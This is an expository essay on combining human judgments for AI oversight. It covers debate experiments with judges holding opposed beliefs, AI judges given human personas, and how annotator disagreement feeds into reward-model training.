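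Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. This is true of any crowd, whether or not its members are independent or competent. A developer who can't tell good estimators from bad ones therefore has a reason to average their answers instead of picking one.

But the identity doesn't imply that a more diverse crowd is more accurate, because adding someone with a different view also changes the average individual error. Group A alone would have had no diversity and a squared error of 4, lower than the mixed crowd's 9. A crowd of 80% A and 20% B would have been exactly right, because the offsets would have cancelled, but the developer would have had to know the offsets to choose that mix.

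The identity also applies only to averages, not to majority votes. In the evenly split panel from the yes-or-no example, the average vote is 0.475 if a correct vote counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. That average has a lower squared error than the members' votes do on average. But majority rule rounds 0.475 down to 0, so a developer who has to use it to choose one answer will still choose the wrong one.

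### Why rational people can keep disagreeing

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who start with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Having the same prior means that they would assign the same probabilities to everything before seeing any private evidence. Each person may then see different evidence, but both must update on it by the rules of probability. Common knowledge means that both people know each other's probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

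An opinion carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same prior, and Ann announces that a claim is 80% likely to be true while Ben thinks it is 30% likely. Ben can infer that Ann has seen evidence in its favour, so he revises his estimate and announces the new one. Ann then learns something about Ben's evidence from his new estimate. If they keep exchanging estimates, they can't settle permanently on different numbers.

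Annotators who never see each other's ratings don't meet the condition of common knowledge. The requirement of a common prior is a more serious obstacle, because people in a polarised pool start with different beliefs. Suppose Ann begins 90% confident that a vaccine is safe and Ben begins 10% confident. Both read a trial whose result was ten times as likely if the vaccine is safe as if it is not. Ann's odds rise from 9:1 to 90:1, or 99%, and Ben's rise from 1:9 to 10:9, or 53%. Both have reasoned correctly but still disagree, although a second trial of the same strength would bring Ben to 92%.

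More trials bring Ann's and Ben's views together only because they agree about what a trial result means. If Ben thinks the health agency would have published the same result whether or not the vaccine was safe, the trial gives him no reason to change his mind, and neither would fifty more. In Aumann's framework, views about how far to trust a source are part of the prior. People as divided over the CDC as Democrats and Republicans were in spring 2026 don't share a prior in that sense. Aumann's theorem therefore assumes even more than a shared procedure for settling disputes, and it doesn't show that people who disagree are irrational.

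Discussion can still improve a panel's verdict even if it doesn't produce agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people share their sources, their votes become less independent, but each person usually becomes more accurate. In the evenly split panel above, discussion would reverse the verdict if it raised group B's accuracy from 5% to just over 10%. But discussion can also spread misleading evidence, which could change the verdict in the wrong direction.

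### Agreeing on the reasons but not the conclusion

So far each panel has voted on one question, but overseers often have to judge a claim that rests on several others. Suppose a chatbot cites a trial in support of its advice about toddlers' vaccines. The trial supports the advice only if its methods were sound and its results apply to toddlers. Three overseers vote as follows:

| | Were the methods sound? | Do the results apply to toddlers? | Does the trial support the advice? |
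|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Overseer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel accepts both premises by two votes to one but rejects the conclusion that follows from them by the same margin, even though each overseer is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It belongs to the study of judgment aggregation, which Christian List and Philip Pettit helped establish in 2002.

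The dilemma matters because people judge different parts of an argument under different oversight methods. Annotators who rate the chatbot's answer as a whole vote on its conclusion, and these three would reject it. In a debate, the critic has to dispute a particular step. Whether the critic attacked the trial's methods or its relevance to toddlers, the panel would side with the chatbot by two votes to one. The same three people would therefore approve the answer in a debate and reject it in a rating task.

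Which verdict is more likely to be right depends on what the overseers are good at judging. Suppose both premises are true, and each overseer judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. An overseer has to get both right to accept the conclusion, which happens only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. A large panel that votes on the premises will almost certainly reach the right conclusion, while one that votes directly on the conclusion will tend to get it wrong. This is an argument for breaking questions into steps, as debate does. But people sometimes know a conclusion without being able to judge the reasons for it. A parent who can't assess a trial's methods may still have heard from several paediatricians that spacing out vaccines does no good. For a panel of such parents, a vote on the conclusion could be more reliable.

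### The "surprisingly popular" answer

The majority will sometimes be wrong, and a developer without an answer key needs a way to detect this. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose asking people what they think the answer is and what percentage of others will give each answer. The developer then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

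In one example, people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who said no expected to be in the minority, since they knew about Harrisburg and could guess that most others didn't. The average predicted share of "yes" votes was therefore higher than the actual share, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Weighting votes by confidence didn't help, because both sides were about equally sure.

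Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds. Perhaps 90% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it were, and perhaps 60% would if it weren't. People know these figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, below the average prediction, which shows that the answer is no. Prelec and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no question, the right answer always gets more votes than people predict, unless everyone votes for it.

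The proof assumes an unlimited number of ideal reasoners who have the same prior and know how people would vote in each possible world. Their private evidence must also be independent once the true answer is fixed. The rule still works if real people depart from these assumptions in some ways, such as predicting the vote only for the world they think more likely. But if the evidence available to everyone is misleading, the rule can at best identify the answer that fits that evidence.

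In tests on 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues also asked 25 dermatologists whether skin lesions were malignant, and asked art professionals and students to guess the prices of paintings. For a painting worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive paintings are rare, and majority voting counted this shared knowledge again with each vote. The rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of votes for a high price. These results are encouraging, but only 12 to 51 people judged each question, and none of the subjects was one that divides people by party.

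A polarised pool lacks the common prior that the proof requires, so the rule can fail to select an answer or select the wrong one. In the evenly split panel described earlier, 47.5% of people give the right answer. If everyone knows how the two groups tend to vote, they will predict 47.5%, and neither answer will be surprisingly popular. If members of A expect 70% of the panel to give the right answer and members of B expect 40%, the average prediction is 55%. The right answer then does worse than predicted, and the rule selects the wrong one. If the predictions are 50% and 30%, the average is 40%, and the rule selects the right answer. In the Philadelphia case, people who expected to be outvoted knew something that others didn't, but in a political dispute, people who expect to be outvoted may only have a more accurate idea of what the other side believes.

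People can also manipulate the rule by predicting less support for their preferred answer than they expect, which makes its actual support look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people through a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and gives honest respondents the highest expected score. Payment might deter someone who is answering for the money but would do less to deter someone who cares more about the verdict.

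## Experiments with debate judges who hold opposed beliefs

In theory, debate works if human judges meet certain conditions, but only experiments can show how people behave when a debate contradicts something they already believe. COVID-19 suits such an experiment because many people hold firm and opposite views about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

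Each judge read a claim about COVID-19, said whether it was true, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then read three rounds of argument from AI advisers, commented on each round, and answered again. In debate sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy because the latter resembles relying on one chatbot that may be mistaken. The advisers could quote from a collection of web pages that included both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges had to rely on the advisers' arguments alone. Each method produced 448 usable sessions.

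### Debate helped both groups on COVID-19 claims

The table gives the share of claims that each group judged correctly. The consultancy figures follow from the published gaps between the two methods.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | about 56% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | about 64% |

Judges' accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points from before a debate to after it, among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives figures of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics because it compares debate with consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. The groups gained about equally from debate but differed under consultancy, after which mainstream judges were about 8 points less accurate than sceptics.

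Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate particularly helps people with mainstream views by showing them competing evidence and counterarguments. Another possibility is that mainstream judges were more willing to trust an adviser who cited sources, which is a mistake when the adviser is wrong half the time. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference between the groups may be due to chance. The sceptics' 4.7-point advantage from debate was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two groups' advantages (p = 0.13). If beliefs made no difference to how much debate helped, a gap at least this large would still appear about 13% of the time.

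The comparison with consultancy also has a design weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then selected 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group, and they had already practised the task. This doesn't affect the 7-point gains, which compare judges with themselves, but those gains were measured in unusually diligent people.

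Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, in which they talked to one adviser. Judges would have scored better after consultancy if they had reported 50% every time.

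The NeurIPS abstract also covers human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10% across the two subjects. The advantage on COVID-19 claims was about 10 points, so the advantage on climate claims was apparently smaller.

### Opposed beliefs but similar answers

The two groups disagreed about the pandemic, but the sceptics began only 2.2 points less accurate than the other group on the claims they judged. The researchers had tried to find claims on which prior beliefs would matter, using a language model to match claims to their survey questions. Two of the claims help explain why the gap was still small. One was that talking can release droplets that stay in the air for eight to fourteen minutes, and the other was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. A person's opinion about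 where the virus came from is little help in judging either.

The judges therefore disagreed about the origin of the virus and the value of vaccines, but perhaps not about the questions they had to answer. The groups' equal average accuracy might hide opposite mistakes. Sceptics could, for example, have done worse on a claim about hydroxychloroquine and better on one about antibodies. But if there was no gap in average accuracy to begin with, the averages can't show whether debate closes one. The study supports the narrower but still encouraging conclusion that people who reject the mainstream account of the pandemic can learn as much from a debate about its details as other people can.

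### Judges who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions on which a person's general belief does point towards an answer. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including exoplanets, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. A participant assigned to exoplanets first chose between two general statements, either that scientists have confirmed that planets orbit other stars or that such planets remain speculative. The participant then chose between two specific statements, such as that researchers confirmed an exoplanet with the James Webb Space Telescope for the first time in 2023, or that the telescope has yet to confirm any.

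The study included 507 people, about half of whom began with the false general belief. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier sessions. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three arguments of up to 100 words.

| Judges | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
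| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Here the two groups of debate judges began almost 42 points apart, compared with 2 points in the COVID-19 study, and were 26 points apart after the debate. The overall rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was significant (p = 0.028), but neither group's gain was significant on its own after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the gap could also have narrowed by chance.

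The difference between debate and consultancy is clearer in the number of people who changed their answers. In debate, the correct side had an advantage. Of the 54 debate judges who started with the wrong specific answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. Under consultancy, 16 of 39 people moved from wrong to right and 18 of 41 moved from right to wrong. A single adviser persuaded people in both directions, as one might expect when it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

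A false general belief did not seem to make judges harder to correct. Among those who began with the wrong specific answer, about a third switched, whether their general belief was false (13 of 36) or true (6 of 18). The numbers are small, but they are some evidence against the idea that a mistaken view of a whole subject stops people from following an argument about part of it.

Still, judges with the false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time after the debate. Their accuracy had more than doubled, but it remained below the 50% that a majority vote needs.

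Carro and colleagues also tested whether people apply what they learn from a debate to related questions. A separate group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for people who were tested on the question they had seen debated. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the plausible range for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. It remains unknown whether a debate about one claim corrects the belief behind it.

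### Voting after a debate, and talking it over

If individual judges remain unreliable after a debate, combining their verdicts might help, as the proposal for debate-by-jury assumes. After collecting individual answers, Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate but never met into 72 groups of three and counting each group's votes.

The groups' majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Accuracy rose significantly after the debate under both methods (p = 0.028). The 65.3% was the best result for human judges in the study, but weighting by confidence added only two correct groups out of 72. The difference between 65.3% and the 57.6% for individual judges may not be due entirely to voting, because the groups also included people from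 other parts of the experiment, some of whom had done better individually.

The groups' accuracy depended heavily on their members' initial beliefs. With weighted votes, debate raised accuracy from 72.2% to 86.1% in groups where most members had started with the true general belief, and from 19.4% to 44.4% in groups where most had started with the false one. Even after the debate, a developer who recruited mostly people with the false belief would have received more wrong verdicts than right ones.

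Discussion made almost no difference to accuracy, although it gave better-informed members a chance to persuade the others. In this part of the experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then spent three to ten minutes in a chat room with a few other participants and a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, although this gain was not significant after correction. After the discussion it was 62.2%, because six people had switched to the right answer and seven had switched away from it. The chats were short and the participants were strangers, so longer or better-organised discussion might do more.

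In another condition, each participant talked to two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the conversation. None of these changes was significant.

### When confidence is a useful signal

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right, as they were in the debate experiments. Carro and colleagues pooled judgments made after debates and found that 61.3% were correct. Among those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were correct. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgments. A developer could keep the confident verdicts and send the rest back for more work, but would have to train without most of the data, and about a quarter of the verdicts it kept would still be wrong.

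Judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, a larger increase than after debate, but their accuracy fell slightly. A developer who saw only the confidence ratings would have concluded that consultancy worked better than debate.

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people evaluated answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. In one, evaluators became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching the questions online. Someone who already leans towards an answer may look for pages that support it and stop on finding one. If so, two evaluators who agree to look up the facts share less of a procedure than it appears, because what they find depends on which answer they set out to check.

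In the other study, Recchia and colleagues showed some evaluators arguments for both possible answers. This helped them when the system was wrong but gave no advantage overall. Debate may have the same limitation in practice. In the experiments on COVID-19 and on technical topics, neither debater was more likely to be right, so a judge who trusted one blindly would have scored about 50%. A deployed system might be right 90% of the time. A judge who reached 71% accuracy by weighing both sides would then do worse than one who accepted every answer, although the second judge would catch none of the system's mistakes.

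### Can AI judges with human beliefs replace people?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with AI models that are given the beliefs of particular people. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a real survey participant, giving it that person's age, income, religion, political outlook and answers to questions about COVID-19. After debates, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

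Carro and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they told AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief about a technical topic. The table shows how judges with the false belief responded to debate.

| Judges with a false general belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
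| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Two of these three models moved further from the truth after reading a debate that contained the correct argument. Across both kinds of belief, debate improved accuracy significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

The two studies' results may differ because they gave the models different kinds of belief. GPT-4o can adopt a persona who thinks the virus was man-made and still use its knowledge of droplets or antibodies, but an instruction to believe that exoplanets are speculative nearly dictates an answer about exoplanets. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that the studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs override a model's knowledge. They also note that their instructions, which told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if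 the debate gave strong enough reasons, may have seemed contradictory. A model that kept its false belief may have given priority to the first half of the instruction.

The models did have plenty of knowledge to override. Without an assigned belief, the five commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. This left little room for debate to improve accuracy, and it did so significantly only for GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. Accuracy fell significantly for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

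Whether an AI judge can replace a person depends on what the developer needs the person for. If the developer needs correct verdicts during training, an AI judge that is more accurate than people is an improvement, wherever its accuracy comes from. But scalable oversight is meant for questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, and a judge that did well by remembering facts may not do well on those. Assigning the judge human beliefs has no obvious value for getting correct verdicts. The persona judges' 8-point advantage over people shows that they were not reproducing human error, and it isn't clear why pretending to be a particular person should make a model better at assessing evidence.

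Researchers can test a debate method cheaply by using AI judges to predict how people would judge, but only if the AI judges make the same mistakes as people. Neither study found that they do. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the same debates that people had judged, and the judges with personas agreed with the people on 66.1% of claims. This is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because if one judge is right 78% of the time and another 70%, they will agree on about 61% of claims even when their errors are unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, at 67.9%. On the technical topics, people with a false belief often changed their minds, while some models given the same belief became more attached to it. Researchers who used those models in place of people would have concluded that debate makes mistaken judges worse.

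### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss each debate in panels of three or seven. Each panel was split as evenly as possible between judges assigned true beliefs and judges assigned false ones. Some panels were made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others combined models from several companies, with different personas.

Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Uniform panels of seven fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. That fall was not significant, but the difference between the two kinds of panel in how much their accuracy changed was. With three judges, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. The mixed panels combined different models and different personas, so it is unclear from this experiment which kind of variety helped.

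Being outnumbered had a lot to do with why judges changed their answers. In uniform panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Minority judges in uniform panels who were assigned the true belief also gave up correct answers more often than those assigned the false belief gave up wrong ones (25.8% compared with 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% compared with 8.6% in panels of seven). But in mixed panels of seven, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8% compared with 11.1%).

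This pattern is worrying for a method that relies on the truth being easier to defend, but the evidence is uneven. The contrast between uniform and mixed panels was significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). The tendency for correct minorities to give way more often in uniform panels of three was also not significant when Carro and colleagues accounted for confidence. The judges with false beliefs may also have followed their instructions more stubbornly, so their arguments need not have been more persuasive.

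Requiring uniform panels of three judges to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = 0.022), and more than half of the minority judges changed their answers. Accuracy fell most in panels that started with a correct majority, from 92.6% to 81.9%. Uniform panels of three that voted independently were 53.8% accurate, or 55.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Larger panels did no better, as would be expected if copies of one model make correlated errors.

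### The experiment that is missing

Unfamiliar science is an easier test for debate than a question tied to political identity. A person who doubts that exoplanets exist has probably not argued about it with relatives, and no party or social group expects its members to doubt it, so the person loses nothing by changing their mind. The participants' average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly because confirmation bias depends on how familiar people are with a subject, and partly because politically divisive topics often lack a clear right answer.

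The judges of unfamiliar science also had little reason to distrust the sources. If a debater says that NASA has confirmed an exoplanet, most people will accept NASA's authority even if they began with the wrong answer. People who disagree about the answer can then still agree on how to settle it. A debate about vaccines may have no such source, because people disagree so much about whether to trust the CDC. The COVID-19 study came closer to this situation, but most of its questions were about details on which the two groups were equally accurate.

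A stronger experiment would start with questions that two politically opposed groups answer very differently and that good evidence can settle. Whether the MMR vaccine causes autism is one candidate. The set would need some questions that each group tends to get wrong. Otherwise, a debate that pushed everyone towards one party's views would appear to lead them to the truth. Before the debates, the researchers would ask each judge which sources they trust, to find out whether people who share a procedure for deciding what to believe are easier to bring to agreement than people who don't.

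The researchers would then randomly assign judges to a debate, a consultancy, or a second look at the question without any help. Random assignment would avoid the selection problem in the COVID-19 study, and the unaided second look would show how much people's answers drift on their own. Some of the debaters should know the judge's beliefs and be trained to win, because the main danger, according to theory, is a debater that exploits blind spots. In the studies so far, the debaters were ordinary chatbots following instructions, and only the AI judges faced opponents who knew their beliefs. Finally, the researchers would form real panels with different proportions of the two groups and measure how much the verdict depends on the mix.

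Such an experiment would need about 2,800 judgments, or 700 from each group under each method, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two groups in how much better they do with debate than with consultancy. That is about three times as many as Rahman and colleagues collected. The estimate assumes levels of accuracy similar to those seen so far, and it would be higher if each person judged several debates.

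## What disagreement among annotators does to training

Most annotators who train chatbots compare two answers and pick the better one, without seeing a debate. The developer then trains a reward model on their choices, so how a factual dispute among them affects the chatbot depends on how that model turns choices into scores.

### From choices to scores

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell set out in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

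P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability gets to 100%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. If there are only two answers and a share p of annotators prefer A, the best match is

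r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The table shows the result when A is accurate and B is false.

| Annotators who prefer the accurate answer | Its lead in score |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 56% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 40% | −0.41 |

The rows for 56% and 47.5% come from the two-group panel described earlier, in which group A was usually right and group B usually wrong. The accurate answer has a small lead when 60% of the annotators come from group A, but when the groups are equal in size, the false answer leads and training favours it.

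The last step of training can make a chatbot almost always give the answer that a small majority of annotators prefer. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, and r_A and r_B are the reward scores of the accurate and false answers, ideal training multiplies the odds of the accurate answer over the false one by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, β is 0.1, and 40% of annotators prefer the accurate one. After training, the chatbot gives the false answer about 98% of the time.

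Real reward models also generalise, because one model scores answers on every subject. It may have learned from other questions that annotators like answers that cite evidence, which could raise the accurate reply's score. It may also extend a misconception to questions that nobody rated.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The customers' incomes are hidden context because they aren't recorded in the feedback used to train the reward model. Annotators' beliefs about vaccines would be hidden in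 the same way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on data from annotators who disagree ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often annotators prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

Under Borda count, an answer can lose even if a majority of annotators prefer it to each of the others. Suppose a developer collects comparisons of three replies about spacing out vaccines. The accurate reply says it does no good, the false one recommends it, and the vague one tells the parent to ask a doctor. Suppose also that 55% of the annotators know the facts and rank the replies accurate, vague, false. The other 45% suspect that spacing out is healthier but aren't sure, so they rank the replies vague, false, accurate.

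| Reply | Preferred to the others, on average |
|---|---|
| Accurate | (55% + 55%) / 2 = 55% |
| Vague | (45% + 100%) / 2 = 72.5% |
| False | (45% + 0%) / 2 = 22.5% |

A majority prefers the accurate reply to each of the others, but the vague one gets the highest score under Borda count. If the developer had left out the false reply, the accurate one would have won by 55% to 45%. The result depends on both what annotators believe and which replies the developer includes. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

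Hidden context does less harm when it acts like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if it adds independent noise of the same kind to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to annotators. Careless clicks roughly fit that description, but a false belief about vaccines doesn't, because it makes the same people like the false reply more and the accurate reply less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, since a click doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an answer. On a factual question, even an exact average would only reflect what annotators believe.

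They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The model can infer the range because a mediocre answer beats weak answers and loses to strong ones, while about the same share of annotators prefer a divisive answer whatever it is compared with. The researchers tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, and they did not tell the model which comparisons were which. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The drop showed that the annotators had applied different standards.

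A developer can use the predicted range to train a chatbot to avoid answers that some annotators would score very low. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13.4% of the time and was almost as good at identifying helpful replies.

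Judging replies by their worst-case score could backfire in a factual dispute. Suppose the accurate reply scores +2 with people who believe it and −2 with people who don't, and the false reply scores the reverse. Both have a worst case of −2, so a vague reply that everyone scores at 0 ranks above them. The predicted range of scores shows that people disagree, but not who is right.

### Who disagrees

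Much of the evidence on disagreement comes from ratings of offensiveness and safety, where there may be no single correct label. In an early study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts and then measured their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they judged posts with anti-Black content to be (a correlation of −0.57). More conservative people also rated these posts as less racist (−0.44), but Black and white annotators' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and the association with racist beliefs was weaker but still significant.

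Sap and colleagues treat these beliefs as attitudes, but some statements on their scale are at least partly factual. One is that discrimination against racial minorities "is no longer a problem in the United States". Another, that minorities have recently gained more economically than they deserve, mixes fact and value. Because the scale combines the answers, the correlation doesn't show how much of the disagreement over the posts comes from beliefs about how common discrimination is.

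Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke an early chatbot into unsafe replies. After discarding 19 raters for poor-quality work, they compared the majority's labels with those of in-house safety experts. The labels differed on 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts saw a problem and the majority didn't, and in 4% the reverse was true. These experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels reflect what the company considers unsafe and aren't an independent measure of which labels are correct.

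One DICES question asked whether a conversation contained misinformation, so the dataset includes some factual judgments. But a rater's overall label became "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions, so that label doesn't show whether misinformation was the reason. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences of belief from noise needs more work.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants began each conversation by scoring up to four replies from different models. In the US sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

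PRISM says little about factual disputes, because Kirk and colleagues encouraged participants to raise personal values and controversial subjects such as abortion. But they also asked participants to rate how much different qualities matter in a chatbot. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with fairly little variation, while matching the user's values averaged 54, with wide variation. People in many countries apparently want a chatbot to be accurate, although they may disagree about which answers are accurate.

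Annotators can disagree with members of their own political party about as much as they do with everyone else. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) measured how much annotators agreed on whether 2,338 YouTube comments on US news videos were offensive, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Democrats scored 0.18 with each other and 0.15 with everyone else. Republicans scored 0.14 with each other and 0.15 with everyone else. A developer who recruited from only one of these parties would still have had plenty of disagreement.

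### Why they disagree

AI annotators disagree as well. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, asked five models to label chatbot replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. Every pair disagreed on 10 to 20% of the replies. The models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small Qwen models, are now dated, so the figure may not apply to current ones. Oesterling and colleagues expect people to disagree more often, since earlier studies found more disagreement among human annotators than among AI ones.

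Carelessness explains some of the disagreement among people. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These errors leaned in one direction, so averaging would not have removed them. Even random clicking can have this effect on a scale with limits, because someone who clicks anywhere from 0 to 100 will average 50, which raises the rating of a harmless prompt. Some inconsistent annotators may also have been careful but had no settled opinion, since Ghafouri and colleagues note that people often answer survey questions they have never thought about.

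Other disagreements persist among people who are paying attention. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on about half of the posts. They also highlighted the words that led to their decision. Of the pairs of annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% had highlighted largely the same words. These pairs seem to have noticed the same things but disagreed about what counts as hate speech.

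Ambiguous instructions also cause annotators to disagree. Oesterling and colleagues analysed the DICES ratings and found that some annotators had labelled conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others marked a reply as unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions didn't specify whether changing the subject was acceptable.

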